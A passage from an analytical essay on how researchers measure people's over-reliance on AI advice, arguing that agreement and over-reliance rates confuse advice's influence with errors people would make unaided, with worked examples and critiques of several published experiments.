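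People and the AI also tended to be unsure about the same pictures. The advice cannot explain this, because the correlations were measured before people saw any. The rank correlation between people's confidence and the AI's was 0.28 for the weakest version of the AI, 0.43 for the middle one and 0.47 for the strongest. These correlations are moderate, and confidence matched less well on very noisy pictures, where the person and the AI were at opposite ends of the confidence scale in roughly a third of cases.

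### Inferring the answer nobody recorded

To estimate how readily people switch to the AI's answer, the statistical model of Tejeda and colleagues first uses the trials without AI to estimate each participant's ability and each picture's difficulty. From these it calculates h, here the probability that a particular person would classify a particular picture correctly alone:

log(h/(1 − h)) = s × ability − difficulty

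The factor s describes how sharply a picture separates more able from less able participants. For a person with ability 1 and a picture with s = 1, h is 0.73 at difficulty 0 and 0.12 at difficulty 3.

The model then assumes that people always keep an answer the AI shares and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability r. If the AI is right, a person can end up with the right answer by reaching it alone or by switching, so

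probability of a correct final answer = h + (1 − h)r.

Suppose people would get a picture right 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a correct recommendation. The advice corrected half of the errors they would have made alone (0.20/0.40), so r is 50%. This is the earlier agreement formula applied to a single picture, with b = h and d = 0. If the AI is wrong, baseline agreement is (1 − h)/15, on the model's assumption that people's own errors are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories.

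The model lets r vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the version of the AI. People were most likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they switched more often when the version was more accurate. The answer-first experiment showed the same pattern when the researchers directly counted how often people abandoned a first answer that differed from the AI's. This supports the idea behind the doctor example, that people who disagree with advice switch to it more often on hard cases than on easy ones, although confidence is only a rough guide to difficulty.

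The two experiments used different participants, and their results show the same pattern but not the same exact numbers. The model also estimates difficulty from few answers, since half of the pictures had no more than about 15 unaided answers each. If people get a picture right half the time, 15 answers give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The model's assumptions about ability can reduce this uncertainty, but they don't make up for having so few answers.

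The assumption that errors are spread evenly is more worrying, because it rules out features that mislead both the person and the AI. Suppose people recognise a distorted truck half the time and call it a car a quarter of the time. If the AI also answers "car", it will match 25% of their answers even if it influences no one. Under the model, only about 3% of unaided answers should match, so its estimate of r from this picture alone would be about 22% when the true value is zero. In practice, the model estimates each r from many pictures, including ones the AI gets right, which should dilute the error.

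Tejeda and colleagues tested the model by predicting answers they had held back, and found that it somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped. Boidot, who later developed another model using the same data, argues that the way r varies with confidence needs refinement to account for unexpected results.

Despite these problems, the model addresses the right quantity, because it estimates a change from what people would have answered alone.

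### Harder mazes and harder trips

Other experiments vary difficulty but do not compare each decision with an unaided answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits was the way out of a maze. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Six people first tried the candidate mazes without AI. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one failed.

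In the first experiment, 340 participants chose exits with the AI's suggestion visible from the start. Half of them also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. The researchers measured the over-reliance rate, which is how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong. Among participants who did not see the path, this rate was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that larger mazes take more effort to solve, so people more often accept the suggestion instead of checking it.

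That explanation is plausible, but the researchers' selection of mazes would produce some of the difference by itself. People who can reliably solve an easy maze will almost never choose the AI's wrong exit on their own. If they would solve only 70% of the medium mazes alone, and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong exits, they would choose the AI's wrong exit 10% of the time without its help. Harder cases lower baseline agreement overall but raise it where the AI is wrong, because only a person who also errs can match a wrong answer.

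Vasconcelos and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They chose a task with four answers because random guessing would match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no task. More options reduce accidental matches, but the rate at which they still occur needs measuring. During training, the 170 participants assigned to easy and medium mazes each solved two easy and two medium mazes alone. That would make 340 unaided answers at each level, enough to estimate roughly how often people err, but the over-reliance measure doesn't use them.

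The simulated AI in this experiment was also unusual because the researchers fixed its accuracy at 80%, both for participants who solved large, hard mazes and for those who solved smaller, easier ones. In the noisy-picture experiments, where the AI was a real network, people and AI tended to be unsure about the same cases. Fixing a simulated AI's accuracy removes much of this overlap, so the maze results are a poor guide to how baseline agreement changes with difficulty at work.

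The researchers also made the AI's mistakes easier to spot without changing the maze. Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, because a wrong path visibly ran through a wall. In a small follow-up with 15 participants, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the over-reliance rate was 0%. The difficulty of a case therefore depends on the evidence on the screen as well as on the problem.

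Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, gave 258 people trip-planning tasks that varied in how much information they involved and how unpredictable the outcome was. Participants relied more on the AI for complex and uncertain tasks, but less appropriately, while their trust in it did not change. Even if reliance here means only agreement, the increase would suggest that the advice influenced their choices. For an AI of a given accuracy, we would normally expect people who haven't seen its advice to match it less often as the task gets harder. If agreement rises while this baseline falls, the advice must be adding more matches. Checking this would require data on what people choose for the same trips without the AI.

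A finding that reliance merely varies with difficulty is weaker evidence. *Evaluating the impact of uncertainty visualization on model reliance* (2024) reports that when people forecast college admissions at two levels of difficulty, their reliance on the model varied with both the difficulty and the model's uncertainty. If reliance means agreement, this could reflect a change in the model's influence or in how often people would have agreed with it anyway.

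In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) cite the maze and trip-planning studies, among others, as linking harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. In their own experiment, they asked 134 industrial decision-makers how willing they would be to rely on a system for later decisions, but did not measure agreement or switching. For the mazes, at least part of the link between difficulty and over-reliance would probably appear even if participants never looked at the AI's suggestions.

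## Why splitting agreement by whether the AI was right still misleads

Many researchers, including the maze researchers, measure over-reliance by how often people's final decisions match the AI's wrong recommendations. They often pair this *over-reliance rate* with an *under-reliance rate*, which is how often people's final decisions differ from the AI's right recommendations. Suppose an AI misreads 20 of 100 films, and a doctor's final diagnosis matches the AI's on eight of those 20 and differs from it on four of the other 80. The doctor has an over-reliance rate of 40% and an under-reliance rate of 5%.

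Researchers use the same pair of rates when a person checks an AI's draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think harder before they accept AI-written work. On the three projects where the AI's draft contained errors, the researchers counted accepting it as over-reliance. They counted doubting or correcting error-free work as under-reliance.

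The split is appealing because it can distinguish between people whose overall agreement is the same. Suppose two doctors each agree with an AI on 80 of 100 films, and the AI is right on 80. One agrees on exactly the films the AI gets right, and the other agrees on 64 of those and on 16 of the 20 it gets wrong. The first doctor's over-reliance rate is zero and the second's is 80%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends evaluating people's responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately. In one of its studies, people who saw explanations from a language model agreed often with correct predictions but had the lowest rate of "recovery" from incorrect ones, though the differences in recovery between types of support were not statistically significant. The two rates are also easy to compute, since they require only the recommendations, the final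 decisions and the right answers.

Splitting agreement by whether the AI was right still misleads because the resulting rates don't require people's unaided answers. Calling a correct answer after wrong advice "recovery" suggests that the AI's error had begun to mislead the person, who may have known the right answer all along. Campagner and colleagues still classify rates of this kind as measures of agreement.

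### Errors people would have made alone

The problem is worst when there are only two possible answers, because two wrong answers must then be the same. A doctor who misreads a film that the AI also misreads will agree with it even without having seen its answer. The over-reliance rate is then the doctor's error rate on the films the AI gets wrong, and the under-reliance rate is the doctor's error rate on the films it gets right.

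The agreement formula shows how much of the over-reliance rate comes from advice. Write u for the share of the AI's wrong cases that the person would also get wrong alone. With two options, u is the baseline agreement on those cases. If nobody drops an answer that the AI shares, then

over-reliance rate = u + (1 − u)r,

where r is the conversion rate on the AI's wrong cases. The first term would be there without any AI.

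Suppose novices and experts each read 100 films that the AI gets wrong. Without advice, the novices would misread 60, and the advice changes none of their answers. The experts would misread 10 without advice, but with it they switch to the AI's wrong answer on 30 of the other 90.

| Group | Errors without advice | Errors the advice adds | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60 | 0 | 60% |
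| Experts | 10 | 30 | 40% |

The novices look more over-reliant than the experts, even though the AI had no influence on the novices and its advice quadrupled the experts' errors. A hospital that judged reliance by these rates might teach the novices to distrust the AI. That would prevent none of their 60 errors, because they need practice at reading films. The hospital might also conclude that the experts were doing comparatively well, even though switching off the AI would prevent 30 of their 40 errors.

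The under-reliance rate can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the experts ignore the AI's advice completely and correctly read 95% of the films it gets right. Their under-reliance rate is 5%. The novices would correctly read 60% of these films alone, and they switch to the AI's answer on half of the rest, so their under-reliance rate is 20%. The novices therefore appear to under-rely on the AI more than the experts do, although only the novices used its advice.

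When people check an AI's draft, the baseline is harder to define, because a person writing alone would not have produced that draft. One option is to measure how often people miss the same error in a draft they believe a colleague wrote. Someone who would miss it there too may just be a poor proofreader.

### More answer options

As the maze researchers recognised, people are less likely to agree with a wrong recommendation by accident when there are more answer options. With k options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, baseline agreement when the AI is wrong falls from u to u/(k − 1). The next table uses the same novices and experts as before. The novices never switch to the AI's answer, and the experts switch in a third of the cases where their own answer differs from it.

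| Number of options | Novices' over-reliance rate | Experts' over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 37% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | 7% | 34% |

With three options, the two groups are already in the right order. With ten, the novices' rate is fairly close to zero, as it should be, because the AI does not influence them.

But this depends on errors being spread evenly across the wrong options. If a misleading feature such as a growth plate leads every novice who makes a mistake to choose the AI's wrong answer, the novices' agreement rate stays at 60% regardless of the number of options.

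Extra options also don't fix the under-reliance rate. However many there are, only one is right, so a person who would find it alone will match every correct recommendation.

### Skill at the task and skill at judging advice

People who ignore an AI's advice can still agree with it far more often when it is right than when it is wrong, which makes them seem good at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor chooses between two options for each film and never looks at the AI's recommendations. The doctor reads 80% of films correctly, both among those the AI gets right and among those it gets wrong. The doctor therefore agrees with 80% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones. This gap of 60 percentage points comes entirely from skill at reading films.

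Now suppose the doctor starts looking at the AI's answers and, whenever they differ from the doctor's own, switches 40% of the time. The doctor has no idea which advice is good and switches equally often either way. Agreement with right recommendations rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 88%. Agreement with wrong ones rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40, or 52%. The gap is now 36 points. In general, if a person has accuracy h on both kinds of case and the same conversion rate r on both, the gap is

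(1 − r)(2h − 1).

The factor 2h − 1 grows with the person's skill at the task, and 1 − r is the share of disagreements in which the person keeps their own answer. Neither factor measures the ability to judge advice, because this doctor has none. If a redesigned screen made the doctor ignore the AI again, the gap would widen from 36 points to 60, and the designers might well report that they had improved the doctor's judgment of advice. But with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the doctor's final accuracy would be 80% under both designs.

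People who know the answer can use it to judge advice. A doctor who can see the break in the bone knows that "no fracture" is bad advice. But a doctor who accepts advice only when it matches their own reading will make the same decisions as they would without the AI. To gain anything from advice, people have to recognise at least some of the cases where the AI disagrees with them and is right.

*Beyond AI advice* measures this ability using only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. It borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell a signal from noise. The *hit rate* is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong. The *false alarm rate* is how often they adopt it when it is wrong and theirs is right. Their ability to discriminate between good and bad advice is then

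d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. (The prime is part of the conventional name, and d′ has nothing to do with the departure rate d.) The doctor who switches 40% of the time in both cases has a d′ of exactly zero. If we put the doctor's agreement rates of 88% and 52% into the same formula by mistake, we get about 1.1, which would suggest a real talent for spotting bad advice.

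A second quantity, the response bias, measures how readily a person takes advice, whether right or wrong. It is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and positive values mean the person tends to keep their own answer. For the doctor, c is about 0.25. Separating the two quantities matters because the remedies differ. People who take too little advice from a very accurate AI may only need to take more of it, whereas people who cannot tell good advice from bad need some way of checking it.

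### Adding a baseline to the split

Some researchers do measure how people perform alone on the cases the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters who judged whether statements were factually correct, with help from an AI assistant. On examples where the AI was not very confident, raters working alone were right on 71.3% of those the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it misjudged. With one form of assistance, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%.

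When raters chose between two verdicts, the over-reliance rate was 36% with assistance, but the same calculation gives 38.5% for raters who had no assistance. The AI's help improved accuracy where the AI was right, and the researchers found no effect where it was wrong. They suggest that the search results and evidence may have been useful even when the AI's conclusion from them was wrong, and acknowledge that this may be a limitation of how they measure over-reliance. They found that other forms of assistance helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, which we can call harm because of the comparison with unaided raters.

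An overall unaided error rate is also a poor baseline. Raters working alone did about ten points worse on the examples the AI misjudged. Subtracting their overall error rate from the over-reliance rate would therefore remove too little and attribute to the AI some errors that came from harder examples.

Even with the right baseline, the results are easy to misread. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested Top-2 assistance on 122 items from a low-confidence subset, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. The assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong (confidence interval −2.2 to 12.7). The researchers interpret this difference as a sign of over-reliance.

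I don't think the asymmetry between items the AI got right and items it got wrong is a sign of overreliance. If people had relied too much on the AI's wrong answers, we would expect them to do worse on those items than people working alone, but they did slightly better, if anything. We should hope that a helpful but imperfect AI produces a large gain where it is right and no loss where it is wrong. The AI may still have misled some people, with others' improvements hiding the damage, but we can't tell from the asymmetry whether it did.

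### Eight patterns and three sets of labels

If we know a person's first answer, we can sort each case by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right or wrong. That gives eight patterns. Three schools of research label them differently. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view looks only at the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view comes from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, who study how far a technology comes to dominate its users' decisions. Casolin and colleagues set the three vocabularies side by side:

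| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
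| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

"Over-reliance" changes meaning across the columns. In the traditional view, it covers any agreement with wrong advice. In the dominance view, it means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, so someone who sensibly accepts a correction shows "beneficial over-reliance". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* otherwise follows Schemmer and colleagues, but uses "over-reliance" to mean abandoning a right answer after wrong advice.

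These differences affect the reported rates. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams who answered questions with help from AI systems, and counted over-reliance only when a team started with the right answer and adopted a wrong one from the AI. This happened in 1.7% of cases where the team was initially right. A traditional over-reliance rate would also include teams who were wrong from the start, and would divide by the number of times the AI was wrong, so the 1.7% is not comparable with the 60% for novices and 40% for experts.

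In the first row of the table, which causes the most trouble, the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer are all wrong. In a two-option task, all three answers are therefore the same. Under the traditional view, this counts as over-reliance, because without the first answer it cannot be distinguished from the fifth row, where the person was right at first. All 60 of the novices' errors belong in the first row. The experts have 10 errors there and 30 in the fifth. Schemmer and colleagues leave the first row unclassified, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Cabitza and colleagues call the first row detrimental reliance.

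Their label is defensible, because a doctor who is wrong but unsure might take a second look at the film, and an AI that repeats the mistake could remove the reason for doing so. Campagner and colleagues link this pattern to "automation complacency". *AI, Take the Wheel* provides suggestive evidence. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt available correct advice 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% of such opportunities overall. Confirmation probably kept some teams from correcting themselves. But questions on which a team and an AI make the same mistake are likely to have an especially tempting wrong answer, and teams might have stuck to it without the AI's confirmation.

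But the label, like "beneficial reliance", also covers a doctor who ignored the AI. If reliance means dependence, leaving the row unlabelled is safer, though it misses some people whom the AI's confirmation harmed. The shared errors in this row have little effect on Cabitza and colleagues' own measure of automation bias. As Casolin and colleagues describe it, the measure compares the odds of the fifth row with the odds of the sixth, so shared errors affect it only through the total number of cases.

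With more than two options, the first row also includes people who switched from one wrong answer to another because they followed the AI. In the experiment from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, participants decided whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Suppose the patient has a cold. A participant first says influenza, the AI recommends dengue, and the participant switches to dengue. All three answers are wrong, so the case goes in the first row. A participant who sticks with influenza despite the same recommendation goes in that row too. Campagner and colleagues state that their eight patterns assume two possible outcomes. For tasks with more, researchers need to record which answer people gave, as well as whether it was right.

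### Shared errors in ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* brings together ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. People diagnosed skin lesions, examined colonoscopy videos, looked for deepfakes and false headlines, classified reviews, and predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers compared ordinary AI advice with an alternative they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person, also working alone, breaks the tie if they disagree. They simulated the tree by pairing up the answers of people who had worked without AI, so all ten datasets include unaided answers. These answers can show how often people make the AI's mistakes without its help.

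On average, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases. In 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the unaided person disagreed with it. That leaves 10% in which both were wrong, so unaided people already shared about 43% of the AI's errors (10 of 23). Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be from 40% to 47%.

For some of these errors, the person and the AI were both scored as wrong but had given different answers. In the headline study, ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers scored "unsure" as wrong. These responses were the AI's most common type of error in that dataset. A person who wrongly called one of these headlines false was not repeating a claim by the AI.

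The baseline must also have varied widely between tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time on their own. If they did about as well on the reviews the AI misjudged, they would have matched its wrong answer about half the time without advice. For book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time, the same reasoning gives 12%. An over-reliance rate of 50% would then mean the AI had almost no influence on the first group and a lot on the second. Both estimates are rough, because people may well find the cases the AI gets wrong harder than the rest.

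When the AI was wrong and the person had the right answer, people switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time. These disagreements made up 13% of all cases, so the switches made up 2.6%. If people also kept every error they already shared with the AI, they would finally agree with it in 12.6 of every 23 cases where it was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 55%. Advice would account for only about a fifth of that rate, and people would have made the rest of the errors without it.

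The effect looks even smaller when measured by accuracy. On cases the AI got wrong, the confirmation tree was 11.89 percentage points less accurate than people with advice and 17.19 points less accurate than people working alone. Advice therefore lowered people's accuracy on those cases by 17.19 − 11.89, or about 5 points. At a 20% adoption rate, the drop would have been about 11 points.

Part of the difference probably comes from weighting. The 77% is the AI's average accuracy across the ten datasets, with each dataset counted equally. The accuracy comparisons come from a statistical model fitted to all 3,220 cases together, 1,983 of which are from the study of rearrests. We should therefore be careful about combining the 43% with the 5 points. People may also have corrected some errors they initially shared with the AI, which would reduce the net loss.

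The adoption rate also has weaknesses. In six of the ten datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, so the researchers could count how often they switched to the AI's answer. But even in these datasets, a changed answer isn't always due to the AI. In the colonoscopy study, at least two weeks passed between the two rounds, and doctors who look at a difficult video twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason.

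In the other four datasets, different people worked with and without AI, so the researchers inferred adoption by comparing the two groups, using the acceptance rate explained earlier. They set negative results to zero, which can make adoption look more common than it was. But they also entered zero when everyone in the unaided group agreed with the AI and when the ratio was above 1, both of which lower the average. Without the case-level results, it's hard to say which effect is larger.

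In the same data, the gap between agreement with right advice and agreement with wrong advice reveals little about how well people judged the advice. Before seeing any advice, people agreed with the AI on about 73% of the cases it got right and 43% of those it got wrong, a gap of roughly 29 points. The published adoption rates, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong, would bring final agreement to about 82% and 55%, a gap of 27 points. So the gap was already there before anyone saw a recommendation, and it shrank slightly even though people adopted right advice more often than wrong advice.

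The tiebreakers judged each case alone, without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, they made the same mistake as the AI in 53% of cases. The traditional measure would count this as a 53% over-reliance rate, even though they had no advice to rely on. The tiebreakers avoided the AI's mistake in only 47% of these cases, compared with 80% for people who received advice. *Beyond AI advice* describes this difference as advised people being better at rejecting incorrect advice, but the tiebreakers had no advice to reject, and they weren't defending a right answer they had already given.

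That 53% is higher than it should be if unaided people shared only 43% of the AI's errors. Cases that the first person gets right tend to be easier, so the second person should err on them less often than average. The likely reason is again that the two figures weight cases and datasets differently. The 43% may also be too low for the collection as a whole, which is mostly rearrest cases.

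## When differences in agreement between groups show a difference in influence

Many researchers use agreement rates only to compare conditions, without claiming that the rates measure reliance. Suppose 100 doctors read the same films with the same AI, and a coin toss decides which doctors also see a written explanation of each recommendation. The doctors without explanations agree with the AI on 85% of films, and the doctors with explanations agree on 90%. Much of this agreement would have occurred without the AI, but random assignment makes that part about equal in both groups, so it can't explain the difference of five percentage points. This argument is the best defence of agreement rates, and it is sound for many experiments.

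### Why the baseline cancels

Baseline agreement depends on who the people are, which cases they judge and what the AI recommends. If researchers assign people at random and keep the cases and recommendations the same, b is equal in both groups, apart from chance differences. Write r₀ and d₀ for the conversion and departure rates without explanations, and r₁ and d₁ for the rates with them. Subtracting one agreement rate from the other gives

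A₁ − A₀ = (1 − b)(r₁ − r₀) − b(d₁ − d₀).

If the explanations change neither rate, the difference in agreement between the groups is zero, however large b is. Otherwise, the difference is the extra movement toward the AI's answer minus the extra movement away from it, which is a difference in net influence. A difference in over-reliance rates also shows a difference in influence, because the errors people would have made alone are equally common in both groups and cancel out.

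However, the change in conversion rate that a given change in agreement implies still depends on b. If b is 0.80 and nobody drops an answer the AI shares, a rise in agreement from 85% to 90% means that the conversion rate doubled from 25% to 50%. If b is 0.40, the same five-point rise means that the conversion rate rose by only about eight points. Comparing the size of an effect on agreement across tasks is therefore risky. An explanation that raises the conversion rate by 25 points everywhere adds five points of agreement where b is 0.80 and ten where b is 0.60.

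### Explanations that raise agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noted that explanations had improved decisions only in studies where the AI alone outperformed both the people and the best human-AI team. There, an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more. They therefore used three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as their participants, and had it explain its recommendations in some conditions. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People with AI advice were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain.

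Matching the AI's accuracy to the participants' makes the test more informative. When a person and an AI disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of their disagreements, so switching more often without knowing who is right leaves accuracy unchanged. The results fit that pattern. Because the groups were comparable and saw the same cases, baseline agreement cannot explain the rise in acceptance. The comparison is therefore good evidence that explanations increased the AI's net influence, but it can't be used to work out how much of the acceptance in either condition came from the AI.

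Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens to accuracy when people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all. For a two-option task, with m for the AI's accuracy and A for the agreement rate, expected accuracy is

Am + (1 − A)(1 − m).

If the AI is right 70% of the time, raising agreement from 50% to 90% raises accuracy from 50% to 66%, even though nobody has become better at spotting errors. Two hypothetical explanations could also both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. One lowers agreement from 50% to 30% because people stop following wrong recommendations. The other raises agreement to 90%, but the only recommendations people still override are correct ones. The two explanations would look equally good if only accuracy were reported, but a randomised comparison of agreement would show that they moved people in opposite directions.

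More agreement also makes it easier to beat the AI by luck. Suppose an AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and a person overrides five of its recommendations at random. The person will be more accurate than the AI if at least three of those five recommendations were wrong, and Schoeffer and colleagues put the probability of this at about 31%. Someone who overrides 50 at random has about a 1% chance of beating the AI. An intervention that raises agreement could therefore make people seem to complement the AI when they are overriding it at random.

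Schoeffer and colleagues apply their framework to an earlier experiment that varied which features of a case the AI's explanations highlighted. The AI was right 57.1% of the time. Participants agreed with it in 59.6% of cases without explanations, 61.0% when explanations highlighted task-relevant features, and 56.5% when they highlighted gendered features. The task-relevant explanations increased agreement with wrong recommendations from 21.5% to 23.5% of all cases, while agreement with right ones fell slightly, from 38.1% to 37.5%. Participants' accuracy fell from 59.5% to 56.9%. These shifts are small, but readers of a study that reported only total agreement could easily miss that agreement rose only for wrong recommendations.

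### Judging the prices of used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which baseline agreement should cancel out when the groups are compared. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings from a pool of 64, and saw photographs, technical specifications and a recommendation from GPT-5.1 from the start. The AI was right on exactly 75% of the listings. The researchers randomly assigned 60 participants to each of four displays. Two displays showed the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications alongside its overall recommendation. Two displays included written explanations.

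| Display | Agreement, all listings | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 65% | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| With separate assessments | 70% | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 69% | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| With both | 74% | 77% | 65% | 67% |

The separate assessments raised agreement by about five points, both with and without explanations. Nobody answered without the AI, so we don't know how much of the 65% in the first row came from its influence. But participants in each condition drew their listings from the same pool in the same way, so the five-point increase is a sound estimate of the change in net influence.

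We can also put limits on the change in the conversion rate. If no participant abandoned an answer that matched the AI's, baseline agreement was at most 65%, the agreement rate with the recommendation alone. In that case, the separate assessments raised the conversion rate by between 5 percentage points (if baseline agreement was zero) and about 15 (if it was 65%).

Random assignment protects the comparison only if the groups stay comparable afterwards. Mishra and colleagues excluded 12 people who failed a comprehension check twice. The check had an extra question for participants who would see the separate assessments, so it could have removed more careless participants from those conditions than from the others. But even if all 12 came from those conditions and would have agreed with the AI 20 percentage points less often than the rest, excluding them would have changed the result by less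 than two percentage points.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the richer displays made people agree more without helping them distinguish right advice from wrong. Agreement rose by 9.2 points, before rounding, from the first row to the last. If it had risen equally for right and wrong recommendations, accuracy would have risen by half as much, 4.6 points, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Accuracy actually rose by 5.1 points, so the extra agreement accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

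Without participants' unaided answers, we can't tell whether the separate assessments made people slightly better or slightly worse at judging advice, because equal rises in agreement need not mean equal rises in conversion. The assessments raised agreement by 4.9 points when the AI was right and 6.1 points when it was wrong. Suppose participants alone would have judged 60% of both kinds of listing correctly. They would then have disagreed with 40% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, so the conversion rate would have risen by about 12 points for right advice and 10 for wrong. If they would instead have misjudged 55% of the listings the AI got wrong, they would have disagreed with only 45% of the wrong recommendations, and the rise for wrong advice would have been about 14 points.

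Explanations raised agreement by 4.7 points when the AI was right and by 2.3 points when it was wrong. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant (p = .40), but with only 960 decisions on wrong recommendations, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in people's ability to judge the advice.

### Different people or different cases

Outside randomised experiments, the baseline usually differs between groups. Suppose one hospital uses an AI for routine screening, where its doctors would match the AI on 90% of films without its advice. Another uses the AI for difficult referrals, where its doctors would match it on 60%. If doctors at both hospitals switch to the AI's answer in 30% of the remaining cases, agreement is 93% at the first and 72% at the second. The 21-point difference comes entirely from the baseline. Comparing experts with novices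 causes the same problem even on identical films, because their unaided answers differ.

Comparing agreement rates between published studies is no safer. In another experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues re-analyse, participants agreed with an AI in about 86% of cases, compared with roughly 60% in the experiment on highlighted features. The tasks, participants and AI all differed, so the gap can't show which AI had more influence.

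The panel experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* shows how hard this problem is to spot when the same people judge both sets of cases. Participants predicted people's income, reoffending or dating choices, and some received advice from three AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that classifies a case through a series of questions, and each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. The researchers compared how often participants agreed with the majority of the AIs when all three agreed and when they split two to one.

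The researchers randomly assigned the number of AIs, but whether a panel was unanimous depended on the case. Participants answered before seeing the advice, so we can check whether the unanimous and non-unanimous cases were comparable. If participants switched to the majority's answer in a share s of initial disagreements and never dropped an answer they shared with the majority, their initial agreement was (A − s)/(1 − s), where A is their final agreement.

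| Task | Panel | Final agreement | Switched, among initial disagreements | Estimated initial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 97% | 84% | 81% |
| Income | Split | 73% | 44% | 52% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 91% | 56% | 80% |
| Reoffending | Split | 70% | 28% | 58% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 93% | 63% | 81% |
| Dating | Split | 67% | 35% | 49% |

The two sets of cases were not comparable. For income, final agreement was 24 points higher with unanimous panels than with split ones, but initial agreement was already about 29 points higher. In the other tasks, the estimated initial gap is also at least as large as the final one. These estimates are rough, because they use averages across participants and assume that participants never dropped an answer they shared with the panel. If they dropped a tenth of the answers they shared with a split panel on income, initial agreement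 there would be 63% instead of 52%, and most of the final gap would still have existed before the advice.

Participants' confidence before the advice supports this reading for two of the tasks. On a scale from 0 to 6, it averaged 3.90 for unanimous cases and 3.47 for split cases in the income task, and 3.86 and 3.58 in the dating task. In the reoffending task, the two averages were almost the same (3.66 and 3.69).

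People did switch about twice as often when the panel was unanimous, and this is much better evidence than the difference in agreement that unanimous panels had more influence. But it doesn't show that seeing a unanimous panel caused the extra switching. Unanimous cases may have had clearer evidence, so people who got them wrong at first could more easily have noticed their mistake on a second look. The paper's claim that high consensus "fostered overreliance" is stronger than its design can support.

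The same data might allow a better test. Each participant received a random selection of decision trees, so the same profile probably came with a unanimous panel for some participants and a split one for others. Comparing those participants' answers when the majority recommendation was also the same would keep the difficulty of the case from distorting the result.

Mishra and colleagues used more comparable sets. The photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed on 32 listings and conflicted on another 32, and the AI was right on 75% of each set. But the two sets contained different cars. Even in the conditions that hid the separate assessments, participants overrode the AI when it was wrong on 46.2% of conflicting listings and 37.5% of agreeing ones, so seeing a conflict can't explain the difference. The difference may be due to chance, since the AI was wrong on only eight listings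 in each set.

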